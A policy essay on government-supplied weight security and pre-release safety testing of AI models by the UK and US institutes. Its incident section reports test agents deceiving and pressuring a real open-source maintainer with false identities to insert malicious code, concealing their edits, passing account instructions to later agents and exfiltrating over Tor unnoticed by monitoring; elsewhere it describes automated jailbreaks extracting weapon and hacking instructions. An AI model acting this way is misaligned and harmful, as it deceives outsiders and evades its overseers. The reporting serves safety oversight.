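# Government-supplied weight security and safety testing for new AI developers

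## What new AI developers must protect and test, and who pays for it

Governments can support companies that build advanced AI models by supplying security and testing. A government can provide a team that tests a model for dangerous abilities, or a guarded data centre in which to train and run it, so that the company does not have to build its own. Economists call this kind of non-cash help in-kind support. A government can also make a licence, contract or subsidy conditional on the company arranging adequate security and testing itself.

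Whether the government supplies security and testing matters most for new entrants, developers that are starting to build models near the frontier without the security staff, facilities and test teams of established laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Public institutes in Britain and the United States already test some companies' models before release. A government data centre able to protect a model from the most capable foreign intelligence services has been proposed but not built.

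### Model weights and what a thief gains

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as representing what the model knows. Training a model costs far more than using it to answer requests, which is called inference. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process about 750 words. Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only for inference. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND considers the architecture harder to guard than the weights and thinks a thief might infer it from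 them.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and watch their services for misuse. Theft of the weights defeats both protections. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on security, pointed out in the talk *Security* that anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The developer also can't see the thief's requests and has no account to close. CBS News reported that Anthropic could ban users whose work with its Claude models might have supported biological weapons development, because those models run on systems the company oversees.

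When a thief steals a model's weights, the developer loses a trade secret, but the people the thief then attacks with the model, through their computers or with a pathogen, may lose far more. Those people had no say in how well the company guarded the weights. Tampering can also hurt outsiders, since an intruder who alters the weights instead of copying them can plant behaviour that appears only once customers depend on the model. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classed both theft and malicious modification of weights as a "Critical Safety Incident".

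Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Reuters knew of few cases in which hostile actors had stolen model weights. The article covers a congressman's request that five large developers disclose every known attempt. RAND counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, by early 2024. Its experts also said that most operations by the best-resourced states never become public, so the small number of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe.

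### What pre-deployment testing looks for

Before a release, testers try to find out what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards would prevent it. They measure dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also try to persuade the model to answer requests it normally refuses. Some testers also study propensities, meaning what the model tends to do unprompted when it has tools and access.

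A released model's refusals hide what it could do without them, so developers keep other versions for testing. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security inside AI companies, describes "helpful-only" models, which lack safeguards, and models that a company has trained further on, say, biological data to find the limits of their abilities. The essay treats these versions as especially risky to store. They also give a developer its best indication of what a thief could make from stolen weights.

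Test results help determine how much security a model needs. Many developers have written policies that require stronger protection for a model that crosses a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by the AI evaluation organization METR, counts nine companies whose policies contained capability thresholds in August 2025 and eleven whose policies covered weight security. An entrant with no test team cannot tell which threshold its model has crossed, so it does not know how much security it needs. A test in the last weeks before release comes too late to protect the model during development, because the weights exist as soon as training ends and partial copies exist before that.

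### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the field judge how much security is enough using a scale RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to gain access to weights, from cracked passwords to an armed break-in, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. They then assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers could carry out the attack it blocks. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also taken every measure in SL1 to SL3.

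| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own disgruntled staff | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying |
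| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The hardware limit on transfer speed at SL4 relies on the weight files being large. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in 33 minutes through a channel that carries one gigabyte a second. At one megabyte a second, the copy would take 23 days, and someone might notice. The slower channel can still carry the model's ordinary answers because they are text. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it was among the most useful available, while others thought it would do little and would obstruct legitimate work.

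The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The higher levels are therefore based on an average of their judgements, and RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Attackers at this level may number over 1,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), and can recruit employees, tamper with hardware in transit and break into networks, all in one operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a first standard for the level, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) contains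 a design for facilities that would meet it. SL5 would not require isolating a whole company, though. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work needs no direct access to the full model's weights.

Estimates of developers' current security levels come from observers rather than auditors. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were between the end of SL2 and a solid SL3, with some far lower. A year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed leading companies at roughly SL3 and credited Anthropic with a few SL4-type measures, such as running only approved programs. The essay also lists lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026, including one in which outsiders used its Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. As far as the account goes, they did not take the weights, but SL3 is supposed to protect against trusted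 insiders, and a contractor's access is close to an insider's.

An entrant cannot move up this scale just by buying a certified product. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most common security standards with the way training works and found that they were designed for ordinary data centres. The standards assume that operators can inspect traffic as it enters or leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips inside, where there are no inspection points. The cluster also saves checkpoints, which are portable copies of the half-trained model used to resume work after a fault. Developers either follow standards that fit badly or improvise their own, which takes experienced staff that an entrant is short of.

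### Why developers spend too little

Weights are valuable property, so every developer has some reason to guard them. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that developers still spend less on this than the public would want, because most of the harm from theft or tampering falls on others and because a company that invests heavily on its own loses ground to its rivals. The essay is advocacy for a large federal programme, written by the team behind RAND's security levels, but its economic reasoning is standard.

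Call the entrant Alder. Its model is good enough at cyberattack to worry a government, and its security is at SL2. Moving to SL3 would cost $25 million a year in staff and equipment. The added precautions would also slow its researchers, and the ground lost to competitors would be worth another $12 million. In return the chance of theft in a given year would fall from 15% to 5%. A theft would cost Alder $100 million and everyone else $2 billion. (All these figures are made up to show the reasoning.)

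Alder considers only its own costs and gains. Cutting the risk of a $100 million loss by ten percentage points is worth $10 million to Alder, but the upgrade costs $37 million, so it stays at SL2. The same cut is worth $210 million to society, far more than the upgrade costs. In general, a firm buys a measure of cost *c* that cuts the probability of theft by Δ*p* when *c* < Δ*p* × *own loss*, whereas the public would want it to buy whenever *c* < Δ*p* × (*own loss* + *others' loss*). Firms therefore don't buy measures whose cost falls between those two bounds.

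The gap is probably wider for a new developer than for an established one. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, and a firm of that size has a lot to lose and the money to protect it. Alder has little revenue at stake, but its model, if stolen, could do as much damage as an equally capable model stolen from a larger rival.

Much of the $12 million reflects ground lost to rivals, and most of it would disappear if every competitor slowed down equally. RAND expects the losses in productivity to grow sharply from SL4 upwards. Anthropic's scaling policy, which ties safeguards to capabilities, includes recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following unilaterally. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the recommendation on security names SL4. A company has obvious reasons to say that its restraint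 depends on everyone else's, so the passage doesn't show how much ground Anthropic would really lose. It does show that one of the richest developers will not promise SL4 on its own, even while its safety roadmap says that it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness on security.

### The worst-protected copy

The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in a 1983 article called *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined a low, round island whose residents each own a wedge of land and build the stretch of sea wall along their own shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Everyone's protection equals the height of that stretch, however high the others build:

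protection = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Many shared benefits depend instead on the total of everyone's contributions, so people are tempted to leave contributing to their neighbours. Hirshleifer found that islanders do somewhat better than this, because nobody can shelter behind a neighbour's taller wall. His result depends on the islanders being similar. A resident who is poor, or whose land is worth little, builds a low wall, and then the others gain nothing by building higher than that.

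When several developers have models with the same dangerous capability, such as running cyberattacks, a thief needs only one of those models and will target the developer with the weakest security. Suppose that three established laboratories each face a 2% chance of theft in a year, that Alder, a new developer, faces 15%, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.98³ × 0.85, or 20%. If all three established laboratories halve their risk, the total falls only to 17.5%. If Alder alone moves to SL3 and its risk drops to 5%, the total falls to under 11%. This is the best argument for spending public money on new developers in particular, and it holds whether or not they are important companies.

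The same rule applies within a company. RAND warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another, and an attacker could steal the weights from a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

Theft is only one way to obtain dangerous capabilities, so Alder's security matters to others only while its model can do something dangerous that a criminal or a hostile state cannot get more easily elsewhere. They could download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models as performing near the frontier. They could also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six firms based in China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA,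 FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the distiller only needs to ask the model questions. A spy can also steal the methods a developer used to build its model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of them.

The value of protection also falls over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it, and how more actors then find it worth acquiring. In Alder's case, the $2 billion of harm to others should be counted at less each month, and at zero once an equally capable model is free to download. The strongest models have no free equivalent yet. CBS News reported that even Moonshot, the Chinese developer of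 Kimi K3, says its model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Weight security therefore only delays the spread of a capability. Thiergart adds that weights are worth guarding even after rivals have caught up, because a state with an equally good model of its own still has a motive to sabotage yours.

### Conditions, cash and services for one entrant

A government that wants Alder to reach SL3 can offer it help on condition that it does so, give it money, or provide the security itself. With the invented figures, these three policies produce very different results.

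| Policy | What Alder weighs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity, but only at SL3 | $37 million in costs against $10 million in lower risk plus the value of the electricity | SL3 if the electricity saves more than $27 million a year |
| Grant of $25 million without strings | The same costs and gains as before, with $25 million more in the bank | SL2; the grant goes on chips |
| Place in a free SL3 enclave | $12 million in slower work against $10 million in lower risk | Nearly SL3; Alder needs a further inducement of just over $2 million |

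Thiergart suggested the electricity condition in her talk, along with exemptions from building rules. A condition costs the government nothing if the company turns it down, but the weights are then no better protected. Alder could not turn down a legal duty, and a duty that bound every rival would also remove much of the $12 million penalty for going first. A legal duty might equally drive the entrant out of the market. A separate RAND report on compliance outlines a government-enforced standard for high-risk developers, a programme that authorises companies for federal use, and a consortium that certifies its members. All three need a standard that an inspector can check against, and the gaps that the Foundation for American Innovation found make such a standard hard to write at present. The RAND report's fourth model, in which companies regulate themselves while the government shares intelligence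 and technical expertise, is closer to in-kind support.

Cash lets Alder decide what to buy, and Alder knows its own needs. But on these figures a dollar spent on security returns Alder well under fifty cents, so its managers would probably find a better use for the money. The government can demand receipts and send auditors, but that makes security spending a condition of the grant. Developers also need some help that they can't buy, even with a grant. For example, IFP proposes that American intelligence agencies attack developers' systems every quarter, using techniques that commercial testers cannot reproduce, and share what they know about foreign plans to steal models.

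A secure enclave is a closed facility or network, run to a set security standard, where a developer keeps and uses its models and data. Supplying one instead of money would prevent Alder from spending the aid on something else. But it would not reduce the $12 million a year that Alder loses to slower work, and could increase it. Thiergart doubts that government practice suits AI companies, because security clearances take too long, many technical staff are foreign citizens, strict separation of teams would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. If the enclave's rules raised Alder's loss to $30 million a year, it would turn down the facility even if it were free.

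Testing is easier for a government to supply. A government test team needs access to the model for a limited period, and Alder's researchers can keep working where they are. The finding may be unwelcome and may delay a release, but testing disrupts daily work very little. A government could also combine these instruments, for instance by opening a free enclave only to companies that also submit to outside tests.

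### Whether security and testing are public goods

Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can be shut out, such as a street light. Public funding alone does not make the rack and the test team public goods in this sense.

A rack in an enclave is a private good in the economist's sense. While Alder's model occupies it, no other developer can use it, and the operator can turn any applicant away. A test slot is also a private good, since a team that spends a month testing one model can't use that month to test another, and it too can refuse applicants. Both remain private goods when a government gives them away, as a hospital bed does. Intelligence about attackers is a mixed case. Any number of companies can use the same warning without using it up, but an agency can restrict it to people with clearances, and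 usually does.

Anyone is free to use RAND's published lists of security measures, and a test procedure that an institute puts on its website is as useful to the fiftieth developer as to the first. But new developers lack the staff to carry out these methods. Testers also cannot publish everything, because a detailed set of questions about making pathogens would teach people who might misuse it, and developers could train their models on published questions until the scores were meaningless.

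The clearest public good here is the prevention of harm, and the rack is only an input to it. If Alder's weights stay safe, a hospital that a thief would otherwise have attacked can keep treating patients. The hospital has paid nothing and has probably never heard of Alder. Its protection doesn't reduce anyone else's, and no one could exclude it. Hirshleifer's rule applies because the worst-guarded copy of the capability determines how much protection everyone gets.

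If the government pays in order to prevent harm, it should give scarce racks and test slots to developers whose models are dangerous and poorly protected, whatever their commercial prospects. If it instead picks the most promising companies, it is running an industrial subsidy, which may be justified on other grounds but not by the harm that weight theft does to outsiders.

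## Free model testing by the UK AI Security Institute

Britain has the world's best-funded government body for AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Prime minister Rishi Sunak announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It tests models before release for companies that agree to share them. In mid-2026, its *About* page listed funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Its American counterpart has a 2026 budget of about $10 million, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

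The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Britain has no major AI developer. British taxpayers therefore mostly pay to test American companies' products. That is a sensible use of the money if the aim is to prevent harm, because a criminal can use an American model to attack a British hospital. But AISI has little power over these companies. It cannot require them to provide a model, and in its first account of its methods the AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "not a regulator".

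### From agreement to report

A test begins with a voluntary agreement. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, listed a research partnership with Google DeepMind and wider memoranda between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI.

Developers may want to release a model within weeks, so staff at the AI Security Institute do much of the work before they see it. They write the tasks, decide how to score them and draft the report of results. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, calls this preregistration. The staff also use separate code names for the company and the exercise, and they share details only with people on a named list.

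AISI then asks for access to the version of the model that the public will get and to a helpful-only version, which has no trained refusals. It wants to switch the developer's safety filters on and off and to train the model further on its own examples. Testers reach the model through an interface, so the weights can stay on the developer's machines. AISI also asks the developer to promise not to log the test questions, to let it talk with the company's own testers, and to share those testers' results. AISI considers all of this necessary for a good test, but some developers may grant less. The Star reports that AISI's researchers are not told how the leading companies train their models.

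In 2024 the tests covered help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, the ability of a model to act on its own, effects on individuals and society, and the strength of safeguards. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of effort:

| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run automated question sets and tasks across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
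| 2 | Tune prompts and tools by hand, devise new attacks, study individual successes and failures | One to two weeks |
| 3 | Bring in outside experts at length, and sometimes compare people working with and without the model | Several weeks |

A surprising result in one tier triggers the next. The plan's weakness is that testing would stop if the first tier missed a problem, a possibility AISI listed as an open scientific question. AISI called the tiers a pilot and an ideal, so later tests may not all have followed them.

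Much of a test's value to the developer comes from attacks on its safeguards. In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. Beaumont wrote that such testing with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities in 2025.

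AISI gives the developer no warranty that its findings are accurate and leaves the release decision to the company. It also does not certify models, because its staff considered the science too immature in 2024 for anyone to vouch that a system is safe. A new developer would therefore not get a government seal of approval to show customers.

The public learns much less than the developer does. AISI publishes a selection of its results and keeps its detailed methods confidential. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted 22 anonymised models that AISI had evaluated but only two detailed published evaluations, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has since published evaluations of other named models. It released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, six days after Anthropic announced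 the model.

### How AISI chooses models

AISI chooses which models to test, and its published criteria don't include a way for developers to apply. In 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote that it lacked the capacity to test every released model. It selected models by their estimated risk of having harmful abilities, based partly on the computing power used to train them and on expected public access. Later that year it said it had focused on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and acknowledged that this could miss other models that pose a risk.

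Those criteria would probably miss Alder, the hypothetical new developer whose mid-sized model is unusually good at cyberattack, because Alder would rank well below the large laboratories on training compute. The criteria also leave out how well a developer protects its weights, although a dangerous model is a greater threat to outsiders when its weights are easy to steal.

By Beaumont's count, AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had received Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a letter from its current director, Henry de Zoete, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models before UK access*. In October it was testing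 Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

AISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because it can download the model and run it. In July 2026 it published results for three Chinese open-weight models: Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* also records partnerships that year with Microsoft, on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and with ElevenLabs, on the security of artificial voices.

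AISI has not named any new entrant as a partner in testing a frontier model before release. Cohere, the smallest developer with a memorandum, comes closest, but a memorandum does not show that a test took place. One of the models that AISI has left anonymous could belong to a new entrant. On the public record, though, the free service has gone to companies that already employ their own test teams, and it gives them a second opinion.

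### The price of a useful test

The government pays the staff of the AI Security Institute (AISI), who spent thousands of hours building the tests, according to the institute. Most of them could earn far more elsewhere. The Star reports that pay below the senior leadership is at most £145,000 a year and that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. A new developer would struggle to hire the same people.

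It is less clear who pays for the model's running time. AISI does not say in its public account of its resources whether developers waive their usual charges. Its access to public supercomputers helps with open-weight models, but a closed model runs only where its developer allows, so somebody has to give up time on commercial chips. That cost used to be minor, but in July 2026 AISI published evidence that it no longer is, at least for tests of agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps).

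Testers normally cap the number of tokens, or pieces of words, an agent may process, and if it reaches the cap they stop it and record a failure. In the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the cap step by step and measured how scores changed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, describes the underlying experiment, which used up to 12 models and seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity.

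Scores rose with the token cap in almost every area. In AISI's cybersecurity set, about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by around 25%. The exception was medical questions, where every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. The researchers think extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

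Raising the cap on the number of tokens a model can use changes its test results enough to alter a judgement about danger. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete with an 80% chance of success, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For the best current models on its cyber tasks, that estimate was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. AISI had previously measured the trend in this estimate at the lower cap. At the higher cap, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of a large token budget.

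A low cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each, and fitted this relation:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵏ, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A model needs between five and ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Results vary widely around this trend, and AISI has checked it only in cybersecurity and software.

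Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens (a made-up price) and testers give it ten attempts at each of the 78 cyber tasks. The bill would be at most $19,500 with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but could reach $390,000 with a cap of 50 million, for one model in one test area. The real bill would be lower, because an agent that succeeds early stops early, and token prices tend to fall. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, and it is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. It still acknowledges that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

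A test with a small token budget may be worse for a new developer than a delay. If Alder caps its test at 2.5 million tokens, it may conclude that its model is below the threshold for stronger security and leave the weights at SL2. A thief who copies those weights can run the model without that cap for as long as chips are available.

### Tools that need no agreement

Developers that AISI never selects for testing can still use much of AISI's software. In spring 2024, AISI released Inspect, the framework it uses to write its own tests. Inspect handles the routine parts of an evaluation: sending prompts, continuing a conversation, giving an agent tools and having another model grade the answers. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for isolating agents from other systems, programs for reading agents' long transcripts and, in June 2026, parts of the engineering behind its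 own research platform.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect. They expect it to cut costs for new testing firms. It should also cut costs for a new developer, whose engineers can spend their time investigating its model instead of building testing software.

Testing software is easier to give away than the other things testers need. AISI does not share its sensitive test material, so Alder would need its own biologists to write questions about pathogens and its own hackers to judge whether an attack was serious. State testers can also draw on secret intelligence about what real attackers are attempting, which will not be included in any download.

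### The July 2026 test runs on the live internet

AISI's experience shows that testing can be dangerous. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, its staff ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, asking the agents to break in and find protected data. Staff gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could fetch tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations.

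The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one effort to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. A Mythos 5 agent researched the project's volunteer maintainers and created false identities to press one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

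The agents used the internet connection AISI had given them, and none broke out of the sandbox, the environment that separates them from AISI's other systems. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt can't fully explain what the agents did, because some did the same with correct instructions. AISI is not sure how much the agents' behaviour depended on treating the exercise as fictional.

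What worries me least about a sandbox is its walls.

AISI noticed the activity on the fourth day, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour of the alert, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. This quick response depended on general network monitoring, since nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened. If the agent had not used Tor, the alert might have come later.

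AISI has since begun building finer network traffic controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. Its staff must now justify internet access each time they grant it. They are also checking that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and AISI planned an outside review by METR. In September, AISI reported, this time from simulations, that GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

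A public test service therefore needs a secure facility as well as a skilled team. It has access to unfiltered versions of several companies' models, which makes it an attractive target. AISI also warned in 2024 that testers' work on a model could make it more dangerous. The same applies to a developer that downloads Inspect and tests alone. Alder would run the same kind of agents, probably without a security team that could stop them within the hour.

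### Whether testing should be a legal duty

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Mint, officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with allies. AISI did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to organisations in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was confident that testing would continue, but added that a country using others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

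Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It lists the lack of a legal power to obtain models as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. The proposed remedy, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, is a new regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or ban a release.

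The committee wants that regulator to be separate from AISI, which would supply the technical evidence. ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make AISI the regulator. The committee's version is more likely to preserve companies' current cooperation with AISI. Companies now give AISI unreleased models, and AISI tells them privately about the models' weaknesses. They would have reason to be more guarded with testers who could block a launch.

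Ministers have so far preferred to regulate AI where people use it, through the existing regulators for each industry. They gave that answer when asked about statutory powers for AISI, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records, and repeated it in the Lords in June 2026. Narayan has since softened the position, telling Reuters in August that the government would look at regulation if it seemed likely to help, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. The plans he announced in October, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, would use a cybersecurity bill to deal with the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, but do not include compulsory testing.

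One difficulty is that most leading developers are American or Chinese and, as the committee accepts, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could forbid the sale of untested models in Britain, but a company might choose not to sell there, and someone who stole the model or used it abroad could still attack British systems with it. A British law would also not have settled the September dispute, because Anthropic would then have had two governments asking it for opposite things.

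Legislators would also have to define what counts as a test. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether a duty would cover only the bare model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. Given AISI's findings on token budgets, legislators would also need to set how much computing a test must use, because a developer could otherwise comply by running a test with too little computing to find anything.

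A legal duty would require testing that new entrants now receive only occasionally, as a favour. If the duty extended far beyond the largest laboratories, AISI could not meet the demand with its present staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for private testing firms, and that Britain's national accreditation service certify those firms. A small developer could then apply to one of them for a test, but would probably have to pay for it.

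## Model testing by the US government

The American government also tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. A small office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards, has done this work since 2024. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. In June 2026 President Trump also gave a role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), a much larger agency that spies on foreign communications and helps defend government networks. Under his order, the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to need government attention before release.

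### Agreements with five companies

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements to give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover all frontier developers.

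Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do other research. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests and give CAISI feedback through a working group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

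The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, meaning computers and rooms where testers can use secret intelligence. NIST did not say whether a developer's weights move onto government machines for these tests. If they do, the government holds another copy that thieves could steal.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but NIST counts evaluations rather than models, so the two figures don't show which institute has tested more. NIST's figure also seems to include tests done after release.

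When NIST announced the agreements, it didn't mention a fee or a minimum size for developers, or explain how to get an agreement. The Commerce Secretary has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, so Alder would at least know which office to ask. But the five companies with agreements are all far larger than Alder, and CAISI is a small office with good reason to spend its time on the models that most people will use.

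CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, but it needs somewhere to run it. In February 2026, NIST sought vendors that could set up a newly released model quickly, handle sudden increases in use and keep none of the test data, as Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. The government would pay to run the model, so a new developer that publishes its weights might get a free test, though only after release, when anyone who wants to misuse the model can already download it.

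### What Executive Order 14409 offers a developer

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 sets up a voluntary review for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The review covers no other danger, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

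The review starts with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian organisations defend their networks, 60 days to develop it. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

Secrecy protects the questions, but it also prevents Alder from running the benchmark itself or finding out how close its model is to the threshold. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Alder might therefore learn how its model did only if an official decides to share the results, and it may have no employees with the clearance to read the details.

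The NSA director makes the determination. He must consult the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the president's science adviser, and the head of CISA, but he doesn't need their agreement.

A developer can start the process itself by asking the government, under the framework the order calls for, whether a model still in development qualifies as covered. This may be more useful to a new entrant than anything AISI offers, because AISI chooses which models it tests. The order sets no minimum size for the developer or the model. An answer during development would also give Alder time to move its weights to better protection before training ended.

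However, Alder could not force the government to answer. The order sets no deadline for a reply, and under its closing provisions nobody can enforce it in court against a federal agency. If the NSA had time for only a few models, it could leave Alder's request unanswered.

Once a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". These outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model early so they can prepare their defences. The public may get it later than these partners do.

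A month is short for a thorough test. If testers worked through the three tiers of AISI's pilot plan in order, they would have two to 16 days left for the outside experts, who need several weeks. With more staff, testers could run the tiers at the same time. The possible gaps in the system listed by the Congressional Research Service include reviews that are too short, coverage of too few models, and developers declining to take part.

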